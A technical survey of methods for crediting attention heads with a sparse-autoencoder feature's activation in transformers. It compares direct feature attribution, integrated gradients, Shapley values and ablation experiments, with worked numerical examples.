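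The argument about range also applies to averages, which weakens it. Li and Janson point out that a model's internal values are almost completely determined by one another, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model would never produce. They also note that zero can be a neutral value for a model trained with *dropout*, which randomly sets components to zero. Such a model learns to treat zero as missing information, although it may also spread its computation over more components and become harder to interpret. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image classifiers to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages.

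Zero also has the practical advantage of needing no dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation for mathematical reasoning, where prompts vary so much that a suitable average is hard to define. In a pilot test, mean-ablating either of two groups of five heads lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished the groups. The paper treats zero ablation as a test of complete removal and does not claim that it preserves the model's normal behaviour.

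The choice between zeros and averages sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that mattered for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on a set of word problems fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated whole circuits and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation. Both studies measured task performance, so they are only weak evidence that the choice matters little for a single feature's activation.

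For one feature with fixed head outputs, the argument about range hardly applies, because the threshold function is known exactly for every sum. Nanda's objection still applies, because a head that always adds 100 gets large credit under a zero baseline and none under a mean baseline taken over ordinary text. The zero baseline is better for explaining what keeps the feature above its threshold, and the mean baseline is better for explaining why it fired on this token and not on others.

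## What changes when a head acts through later layers, or when the threshold itself moves?

The analysis so far has assumed that a head affects a feature only by adding directly to its pre-activation, and that the threshold is fixed. But heads also change what later heads and MLPs compute, and under TopK a head can move the threshold. A head that adds nothing directly to a feature's pre-activation can therefore still determine whether the feature fires.

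### Direct and indirect effects

A head's *direct effect* on a feature is its contribution to the pre-activation. Its *indirect effect* passes through other components. A later head may copy the first head's output or attend to a different token because of it, and an MLP may transform that output. Normalization rescales the residual stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the whole stream, so each head also slightly changes the scale of every other head's contribution.

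Suppose head C is in a later layer than A and B, and −3 of its −4 comes from copying something A wrote. A then adds 6 directly and −3 through C. If we remove A but keep C's output fixed, the sum falls to −2 and the activation drops from 4 to 0. If we also include A's indirect effect by letting C recompute its output, C contributes only −1, so the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the activation drops from 4 to 1.

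### Freezing attention and normalization

The −3 that A sends through C is a definite number only if C's output is a linear function of its input. Researchers arrange this by holding some quantities at the values they took on the text:

1. A head's output is a sum over source tokens of attention weight × W_OV x_s, where x_s is the residual stream at token s and W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices. The weights depend non-linearly on the stream. With the weights fixed, doubling x_s doubles what the head copies from it.
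2. Normalization subtracts the mean in some models and divides by a measure of the stream's size. Only the division is non-linear, so fixing the denominator is enough.
3. MLPs remain non-linear, so their outputs count as given inputs, like the token vectors.

Substituting each layer's formula into the next then gives the pre-activation as a weighted sum of token vectors, MLP outputs and constants. This is easy to implement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes "detaching" the frozen quantities so the program treats them as constants when it computes gradients.

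Freezing attention can leave out the most interesting part of a computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token, but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt".

Freezing the denominator can also introduce error. If removing head C shrank the stream so that the denominator fell from 1 to 0.9, the 9 units from A and B would grow to 10, and the activation would be 9 instead of the predicted 8. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this kind of error for heads' direct effects on GPT-2 Small's next-token scores. Estimates with a frozen denominator were off by about 49% of the true effect on average, and by 0% in a version of the model retrained to work without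 normalization. The error for a feature's pre-activation could be larger or smaller, but this result is a reason to check it.

### Recursive DFA and where it stops

With attention and normalization frozen, DFA can continue backwards from one layer to the next. Kissane and colleagues call this *recursive direct feature attribution*. They start with an active feature of an attention layer and split its pre-activation by source token. They then pick one token and use a second SAE, trained on the residual stream, to split that token's share among the features present at that token. They trace each of these features back to the token vector and the outputs of earlier layers. If one of those layers is an attention layer, its own SAE splits its output into features, and the procedure repeats from one of them.

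In their example about Dave, the position of "is" contributed 0.52 to a layer 10 feature. When they split this among residual-stream features, the largest term was 0.13 for the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the stream that its features fail to capture. They then traced a feature that contributed 0.06 back to its sources. The largest were the layer 5 MLP, at 3.14, and the layer 2 attention layer, at 2.61. The layer 2 output included a feature that fires on the word after "Dave", which is how they found that "is" carried information about the name.

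They could not follow the larger source, because each neuron in an MLP has its own non-linear function. The original problem therefore recurs at each of the thousands of neurons in every MLP. The trace also gets weaker with each step, because it follows only one term.

### Carrying the trace through MLPs

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP's neurons with sparse features. Each feature still has a threshold, but because the feature is interpretable, a trace can stop there and start again from the feature's pre-activation.

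Dunefsky and colleagues give the formula for a transcoder feature with encoder weights w. The contribution of source token s through head h is

attention weight × (W_OVᵀ w) · x_s

The bracket carries the encoder weights backwards through the head, which shows what the feature would respond to at the source token. Since x_s is itself a sum that includes earlier features, we can replace it with one feature's activation times its decoder vector d:

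attention weight × activation × (W_OVᵀ w) · d

The earlier feature contributes 6 units through the head if the attention weight is 0.5, the feature's activation is 4 and the final dot product is 3. Only the attention weight and the activation change with the text, because the dot product depends only on the weights of the model and the transcoders.

This finer split can show that one head both supports and suppresses a feature. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-2 Small feature that fires inside square brackets. In texts like "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", an earlier feature for opening brackets supplied 104% of its activation at "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". The share is much larger at "3" because one bracket has closed by then, and a feature for closing brackets lowers the activation. On average, 84%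 of the opening-bracket contributions came through a single head, and the suppression came through the same head, so DFA by head would show only the difference between the two.

Ameisen and colleagues apply the same idea to whole graphs. They use *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

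A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and through heads. All the edges into a feature, including those from token vectors and reconstruction errors, sum exactly to its pre-activation. The encoder has no bias, so nothing is left over. The edges are therefore a form of DFA, with earlier features as the contributors instead of heads, and what DFA cannot show about the threshold applies to them too. A longer route that passes through another feature is also subject to that feature's threshold. Ge and colleagues make this point about their own graphs, where one step is linear but several steps need not be.

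### The heads behind an edge

The edges of such a graph don't show which heads the information passed through. At every layer between two features, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 routes across one layer, 2,197 across three and about 4.8 million across six, before counting the tokens a route can visit. One backward pass through the frozen model gives the total over all the routes into a feature, but it doesn't list them.

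Heads can be measured one at a time. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this by taking the total effect of one feature on another and subtracting the effect of every route that avoids a given head. But the resulting scores can count the same effect twice. Suppose a signal of 1 crosses two layers. Head P in the first layer adds half of what it receives, and head Q in the second adds twice what it receives, so the signal becomes 1.5 and then 4.5. Without P it would end at 3, so P's score is 1.5. Without Q it would end at 1.5, so Q's score is 3. Adding these scores to the 1 that passes through neither head gives 5.5 instead of 4.5, because both scores include the route through P and Q. Dividing that route's credit between the heads requires another rule, such as the Shapley value.

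An edge can also involve many heads. In the same paper, retraining GPT-2 to use sparser attention cut the number of heads an average edge needed to reach 90% of the cumulative score by a factor of 3.4. For the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

### A checkpoint at every layer

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid long routes by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They tried three ways of doing this: replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder, training SAEs on attention outputs, and training SAEs on the residual stream. The first two accumulated so much reconstruction error that it dominated the graphs. They chose the third, although it makes edges nonlinear where they pass through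 an MLP.

An edge between adjacent layers then has three parts, which pass through the attention layer, the MLP and the residual connection. The attention part is a sum over heads, and each head's term is its *head loading*:

loading of head h = a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_OV v_s) × attention weight

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors.

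The loadings matter most when different heads connect the same two tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but the "banana" features don't differ in a way that explains the different answers. The loadings showed that one set of heads carried the edge for yellow and another set for red. To explain why a head attended where it did, Kamath and colleagues split its attention score into terms for pairs of features, one at each token. One set of heads responded to a match between colour and fruit, and the other to a mismatch. Splitting the score this way recovers much of what freezing leaves out, although an attention weight also depends on how a token's score compares with the scores of other tokens.

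However, a head loading uses the target's decoder vector v_t where DFA uses the encoder weights, so it does not divide the target feature's activation. Kamath and colleagues say they ignore the encoders of these SAEs and treat them as a tool for inferring activations. But the encoder and its bias determine whether the sum passes the threshold.

In the earlier example of two similar features, P and Q, DFA gave the two heads 1.8 and −0.8 for P. With P's decoder, (1, 0), instead of its encoder, the heads get 1.8 and 0, so the second head's correction for Q disappears.

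Even if the encoder and decoder were identical, the loadings would be the contributions multiplied by a_t. In the running example, that gives 24, 12 and −16. When the feature is off, a_t is zero, and so is every loading. Head loadings are useful for finding the heads that carry information between two active features, but they shouldn't be treated as a head's share of the activation or as the effect of removing that head.

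### Two thresholds in a row

Once a trace passes through several features, we can apply a rule for dividing credit in two ways. One is to treat everything between the heads and the final feature as a single function. The other is to divide the final feature's activation among its immediate inputs, then divide each input's share among the inputs before it, and so on. Chen and colleagues use the second method. They prove that the total credit is correct at every layer, but the result only approximates the Shapley value of the whole function and may not satisfy the axioms that the Shapley value does.

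Suppose the feature in the running example, F, feeds into a later feature, G. G receives F's activation of 4, a direct contribution of 2 from head B and a bias of −3, so its activation is 4 + 2 − 3 = 3.

The layer-by-layer method first splits G's activation between F and B's direct contribution. F alone would give G an activation of 1 and B's direct contribution alone would give 0, so their Shapley values are 2 and 1. F's credit of 2 is half its activation, so each head gets half its Shapley value for F: 2.08, 1.08 and −1.17. B also gets 1 for its direct contribution.

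For the whole function, we compute G's activation for each of the eight sets of heads. It is 2 for A alone, 1 for B alone, 7 for A and B together, 3 for all three heads and 0 for the other four sets.

| Method | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, layer by layer | 2.08 | 2.08 | −1.17 | 3 |
| Shapley value, whole function | 2.67 | 2.17 | −1.83 | 3 |
| IG, layer by layer | 2.4 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 3 |
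| IG, whole function | 2.57 | 2.14 | −1.71 | 3 |

Calculated layer by layer, the Shapley value gives A and B equal credit, because F is either absent or at 4. In the whole function, F can also be at 1, 2, 5 or 8. IG's layer-by-layer result differs from its whole-function result for a similar reason. When all the heads rise together, F stays at 0 for the first fifth of the way, but in the layer-by-layer calculation for G, F rises steadily from the start.

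The gap widens when the intermediate feature is off. If C contributes −9, both F and G are at 0. When credit is assigned layer by layer, F has none to pass back, so every head gets 0 under either rule, whereas the Shapley values of the whole function are 1.67, 1.17 and −2.83. Layer-by-layer crediting therefore loses one of the Shapley value's main advantages, detecting suppression, at any intermediate feature that stays off.

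### Dividing the credit for a product

Other steps on the way to a feature are non-linear too, besides thresholds. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and many recent models have *gated* MLPs, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a family of methods designed to pass credit backwards while keeping its total constant, needs a rule for such products.

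Multiplying each input by its gradient counts a product twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, the gradients are 3 and 2, so each factor gets 6 and the total is 12. The *half rule* gives each factor 3, the same as its Shapley value or its IG share with a zero baseline. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) implements this rule by treating half of the product as a constant, which halves the gradients. In the paper's tests, this worked better than holding one factor constant and giving the other all the credit.

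Freezing attention weights amounts to that second option. If head A's 6 units came from an attention weight of 0.5 and a value worth 12, freezing gives all 6 to the value. *AttnLRP*, a version of LRP for transformers, gives 3 to the value and 3 to the attention weight, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes. It then passes the weight's share back through the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, to whatever determined where the head attended, including earlier heads. The total credit can change at the softmax.

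Theory doesn't settle which split is right. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares four rules for gates in an older kind of language model. Only the rule that gives the gate no credit follows from *deep Taylor decomposition*, which approximates each layer by a linear function. But according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), AttnLRP's equal split comes from the same framework.

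You et al. also show that the half rule can depend on how a program groups its multiplications. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule credits the factors with 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but with 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The Shapley value and IG credit each factor with 8 in both cases. This is another case where dividing credit layer by layer gives a different result from dividing it for the whole function.

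In practice, researchers mix the rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the half rule for gates but freezes attention weights and normalization. For GELU, it holds the ratio of output to input constant, which is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of zero. Li and Subramani also halve the gradients in gated MLPs. Even if such scores add up, they may not match the effects of real interventions.

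### When rivals move the threshold

Every method so far assumes that a feature's own sum determines whether it fires. With TopK, the sum must also be among the k largest. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses a transcoder that keeps 1,024 features, states that a feature's activation equals its pre-activation, and is therefore linear in earlier features, only if the feature is among those selected. TopK acts like a JumpReLU whose θ is the k-th largest pre-activation among the other features, and removing a head changes that value.

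Suppose k is 1 and a fourth head, D, adds nothing to the example feature but lowers its only close rival from 4.5 to 3.5. The example feature is active at 4. If we remove D, the rival returns to 4.5 and the example feature switches off, although its pre-activation is still 4.

| Method | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 6 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 8 |
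| IG, corrected for the jump | 4.08 | 2.04 | −2.72 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1 | 4 |

D's Shapley value is 1 because D changes the activation only when it joins last. This happens in a quarter of the orders, and D then restores the whole activation of 4.

IG no longer multiplies every contribution by the same factor. As IG scales up the heads together, the feature overtakes its rival eleven twelfths of the way along the path, and its output jumps from 0 to 3.58. The ramp argument used for the JumpReLU still works, but the ramp now depends on the feature's lead over its rival. The heads change this lead by 6, 3, −4 and 1, so IG divides the jump among them in those proportions, and D gets a sixth of it. Automatic differentiation would miss the jump and give D zero credit.

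In a newer design, features in different layers compete to stay active. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32,768 features per layer on a 36-layer model. For each token, they rank the features from all layers together by pre-activation times decoder length and keep the top 360. A head in layer 20 can therefore switch off a feature in layer 5 by raising the pre-activations of features in later layers. The head has no direct or indirect effect on the layer 5 feature's own pre-activation, because layer 5 runs first.

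Fixed thresholds avoid this problem, but they reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Zhuo and colleagues' method left 27.1% of the variance unexplained. A JumpReLU transcoder left 32.2% unexplained, even though it used more active features. Another variant selects features across a whole batch of tokens during training, then switches to fixed thresholds. The switch raised its unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%.

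A researcher can still use DFA on a TopK feature by applying it to the feature's lead over the rival at the cut-off, instead of to its pre-activation. In the example, this gives the heads contributions of 6, 3, −4 and 1, which add up to the lead of 0.5 when combined with a constant of −5.5. This makes D's role visible, and the small lead means the feature could easily switch off. The calculation holds for only one rival at a time, and removing a head may bring a different rival to the cut-off.

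## Do the attributions predict what interventions do?

When an SAE reads a layer's heads directly, the heads' contributions, the bias and the values that replace a removed head's output determine how its removal changes a feature's activation. Experiments are useful for heads that act through later layers, and for attribution scores that leave out some of this information. Most published experiments measure the model's next-token scores, and few measure a feature's activation.

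### Switching off an induction head

The most direct evidence comes from GELU-2L, the two-layer model. Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of head 1.6 with its average on 5,120 random examples and recorded which features were active before and after. The replacement switched off 443 of the 450 features that had passed their test for induction.

That rate of 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers picked features for which head 1.6 had at least 60% of the decoder weight, so these features were already likely to depend on it. The result still supports the decoder score, which could have failed this test because it ignores the encoder and the bias. But it doesn't help in choosing between DFA, IG and the Shapley value, because all three rank a head first when it supplies nearly everything. The test was also unnecessary for DFA, because the effect of this ablation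 on the pre-activation follows directly from the contributions.

The ablation also revealed features that depend on head 1.6 but are unrelated to induction, such as one that predicts underscores in code.

In another experiment on the same model, the researchers altered a text so that the "board" feature no longer fired, then swapped the outputs of single components between the two versions and measured the feature's activation. The activation depended on head 0.2, one layer earlier, which carries information about the previous token. DFA gives this head no credit because it lists only the heads of layer 1. Recursive DFA could miss the head too, because it holds attention fixed, and where an induction head attends depends on previous-token information.

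### The comparison that nobody has run

No study appears to have compared DFA, IG and the Shapley value against ablation for crediting attention heads with a single thresholded feature's activation. The Gemma-2-2B study of repeated tokens measured a feature, but it compared ablation methods rather than attribution methods.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They trained SAEs for models that handle both images and text, and scored heads for features that respond to spatial relations such as "on top of". The score multiplies a gradient by the change in a head's activity when an average replaces the image. The top heads were largely the same whether the gradient came from the normal run or the run without the image. One top head, in layer 13, attended to the right part of the picture. But the researchers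 only checked where the heads attended and did not ablate them. They also took the gradient of the activations' projection onto the feature's decoder direction, which leaves out the encoder and the threshold.

The missing study would take little compute. For heads in the layer that the SAE reads, it needs only arithmetic, and the open question is how many tokens fall in the range where the rules disagree. For earlier heads, it needs a new run of the model for each set of heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) did this for groups of five heads, ablating all 31 non-empty subsets and calculating Shapley-style scores from the results. It measured the log-probability of the model's answer, but a feature's activation would work just as well.

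### Heads that cover for one another

Experiments that treat heads as players and score the model's output show problems such a study might have. Several use *indirect object identification*, the name-completion task about Mary and John on which Li and Janson compared ablation methods. The score is how strongly GPT-2 Small favours the right name over the wrong one. *Name-mover heads* copy the right name to the output. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repeated name, and *S-inhibition heads* steer the name-mover heads away from it.

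Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads with known roles and mean-ablated every possible subset, 1,024 in all. For each pair, they asked whether the two heads together add more than the sum of what each adds (*synergy*) or less (*redundancy*). The answer depends on which other heads are present, so they recorded the most extreme value of each kind. The table gives averages over the pairs with the same roles:

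| Roles of the two heads | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The duplicate-token and induction heads can substitute for each other, while the induction and S-inhibition heads work best together. Two name mover heads can interact in either way depending on which other heads are present, so no single number would describe their interaction.

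A single head's effect also depends on which other heads are present. Head 10.0, a name mover, lowered the score by 0.235 on its own but raised it by about 0.78 in the most favourable set. The paper treats a head's effect on its own as equivalent to ordinary single-head patching. Taken literally, though, its definitions mean that the other nine heads are absent when this effect is measured, so the figure is closer to the effect of adding one head than of removing one. A name mover may well be useless when the heads that direct its attention are missing.

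The ten heads were hand-picked from the model's 144, and the experiment does not test any attribution rule against the ablations. However, the 1,024 measurements would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied redundancy in the same circuit. Removing the three main name movers together lowered the score of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight *backup* heads made up for the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

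Removing one head at a time fails when one head backs up another. Suppose head P contributes 5 to a feature with a bias of −1, and a later head Q contributes 0 when P is present but 5 when P is missing. The activation is 4 with both heads, 4 without P, 4 without Q and 0 without either. Removing either head alone doesn't change the activation, so single ablations give both heads 0. DFA gives P 5 and Q 0, which correctly describes which head wrote to the feature on this text but doesn't show that Q can replace P. The Shapley value gives each head 2 if the researcher reruns the model for every set of heads. If the heads' outputs stay fixed, Q adds nothing to any set and gets 0.

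Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this. A score that uses only a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. Their own method measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They tested how well several scores picked out the eight known backups. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random backup above a random other head, so 0.5 is guessing:

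| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, a version of IG for circuits | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching (gradient times change) | 0.650 |
| Growth in ablation effect once the main heads are gone | 0.941 |

The method in the last row has an advantage because its user must specify the main heads. The choice of heads matters, since the AUROC fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. Comparing two states seems to matter more than how the effect is measured, since a gradient method applied to both states reached 0.938.

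A ReLU alone isn't enough for supporting heads to mask each other's effects in this way. Something else must also change when a head is removed, as Q does. Suppressing heads, like the earlier pair that each contributed −9, can mask each other's effects even when outputs stay fixed.

One remedy is to measure each head's effect while many others are ablated. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found only diffuse effects from single heads, so it estimated each head's importance by ablating 75% of the heads at a time. Using scores from runs that ablated more than half of the heads, it found smaller sets that preserved the model's behaviour equally well.

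### Attribution methods tested on features and neurons

Most experiments that directly compare attribution methods use features or neurons as the players. They reach quite different conclusions, largely because some attribute one quantity and then measure another.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict whether a film review was positive from the SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. One probe was linear, so SHAP, IG and gradient times input gave identical scores. The other had a hidden layer of ReLUs and read 116 features. For that probe, the pairwise correlations between the three methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

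The researchers then changed each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. For the probe with ReLUs, the correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and IG, and 0.20 for gradient times input. The signs of the scores did not help predict the effects, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03. In smaller tests on random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

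So three methods can agree with one another and still predict the model's behavior poorly. But the attributions explained the probe, while the interventions acted on GPT-2. Even a perfect account of how the probe uses a feature could fail to predict an intervention's effect if GPT-2 uses that feature differently. The researchers chose this design to test the explanation against the language model itself. It is a fair test of the whole procedure, but a much weaker test of whether SHAP or IG divides credit well.

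Position was another source of error, because the attributions described only the last token. When the researchers changed features at every token instead of only the last, the correlation for IG fell from 0.28 to 0.15. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves the extreme case, in which a probe entirely misses the attribution of an ablation because the ablation edits only positions the probe doesn't read.

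Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. In 100 pairs they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They tested whether the attributions identified the features whose activations had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely better than chance.

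The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the features for a deleted word are barely active in the edited sentence, which leaves little to attribute. Gradient times contribution similarly misses features that a head has switched off. The result for insertions is also weaker than it looks, because SHAP scores averaged over the whole dataset, which don't depend on the sentence, reached the same 0.792. The methods may only have picked out features that usually matter for sentiment.

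Attributions predict the effects of interventions better when both concern the same output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations of SAE features with their values from a second prompt and measured the effect on the model's choice of verb. They also estimated these effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each feature's activation by one gradient. The estimates were accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too small and integrated gradients (IG) with ten steps was significantly more accurate.

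The accuracy of attribution patching for attention heads varies with the model and the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies (2026)* tested the method on five model families and expected the largest errors where a second-order term dominates, because a single gradient leaves that term out. It predicted high error for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on indirect object identification, but low error for GPT-2 on the same task.

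RelP freezes non-linearities and applies the half rule to improve the gradient, instead of averaging many gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching on indirect object identification in eight models. RelP's scores correlated more strongly with the effects of real patching, but the gain was clearer for the residual stream and MLP outputs than for attention.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with IG on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences to score neurons or features by their effect on verb agreement, then kept the highest-scoring ones and mean-ablated the rest on 40 new pairs. RelP beat ten-step IG in almost all settings, but not for SAEs on the residual stream. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP nearly reproduced the full model's behaviour, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of IG's ten.

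Ten steps may be too few for IG in a deep network, so this experiment partly tests the approximation. *Matryoshka attribution (2026)* allowed each method about 2,000 backward passes and scored circuits made of heads and MLPs. IG narrowly beat AttnLRP, a relative of RelP, on all ten tasks. Both did far better than gradient times input on arithmetic. For addition, IG scored 1.20 and gradient times input scored 0.14. A method that learns its scores by training did best on every task. These results don't carry over directly to a single threshold, where IG has an exact formula and needs no steps.

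These circuit tests also evaluate components in groups. If 200 neurons reproduce the model's behaviour, the method has found a good set, but the score of any one neuron could still be wrong. Some scoring systems also give circuits higher scores for leaving out suppressors. In the running example, keeping heads A and B without C gives an activation of 8, twice that of the full set, so a measure that treats higher as better would rank this circuit above one that includes C. Scores above 1, like many of those in *Matryoshka attribution*, mean that the circuits outperformed the full model at some sizes.

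### Is ablation a fair judge?

All these tests treat intervention results as the correct answer. But shares divide an activation among heads, while ablation effects measure how much it changes when a head is ablated, so a mismatch doesn't by itself make the shares wrong. In the example with a backup, ablating either head alone has an effect of 0, so a rule that matched these effects perfectly would leave an activation of 4 unexplained.

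The choice of intervention can also decide which method wins. The next table adds up how far each method's three scores are from the measured effects in the running example:

| What the experiment measures | Effects of A, B, C | Error of DFA | Error of IG | Error of the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one head, active example | 4, 3, −4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.67 |
| Adding one head alone, active example | 5, 2, 0 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.33 |
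| Removing one head, inactive variant | 0, 0, −8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

DFA does best in the first test and worst in the second, although the feature and the scores are the same in both. In the third test, IG ties with the Shapley value by giving every head 0. Only the Shapley value and DFA identify C as the suppressor, which the total error doesn't show.

The strength of an ablation matters as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge statements true or false, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact they assert. Suppose a component has the value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with a midpoint of m. Replacing its value with v then amounts to a dose of

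λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component alone, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If a is 5 and a′ is 3, zero ablation gives a dose of −4. This pushes the component four times as far past the midpoint as the swap does, which goes beyond removing the information that distinguishes the prompts. Each pair of prompts gets a different dose, so averaging over many zero ablations mixes interventions of very different strengths.

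Varying the dose also led the researchers to another explanation of backups. They changed the dose to the one or two neurons that mattered most and measured how much 81 later components in four models supported the verdict. For 68 of these components, support changed roughly in a straight line between doses of 1 and −1, and 52 of those 68 moved against the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two other doses, depending on the model. Support from a component that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen.

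On this account, a backup head was already counteracting the main heads before anyone removed them, and removing them ends that effect. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, where head A adds 6 to a feature directly and −3 through head C. Removing A lowers the sum by only 3 because C stops copying A's output, so the −3 disappears too. This looks like C repairing part of the loss.

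This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' account of dormant heads. The difference matters for attribution because heads that already oppose the main heads are visibly doing so in the intact model, while a dormant backup may not be visible there. The evidence doesn't yet rule out either kind. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight line, and all seven opposed the main heads, but the other three did not follow the line.
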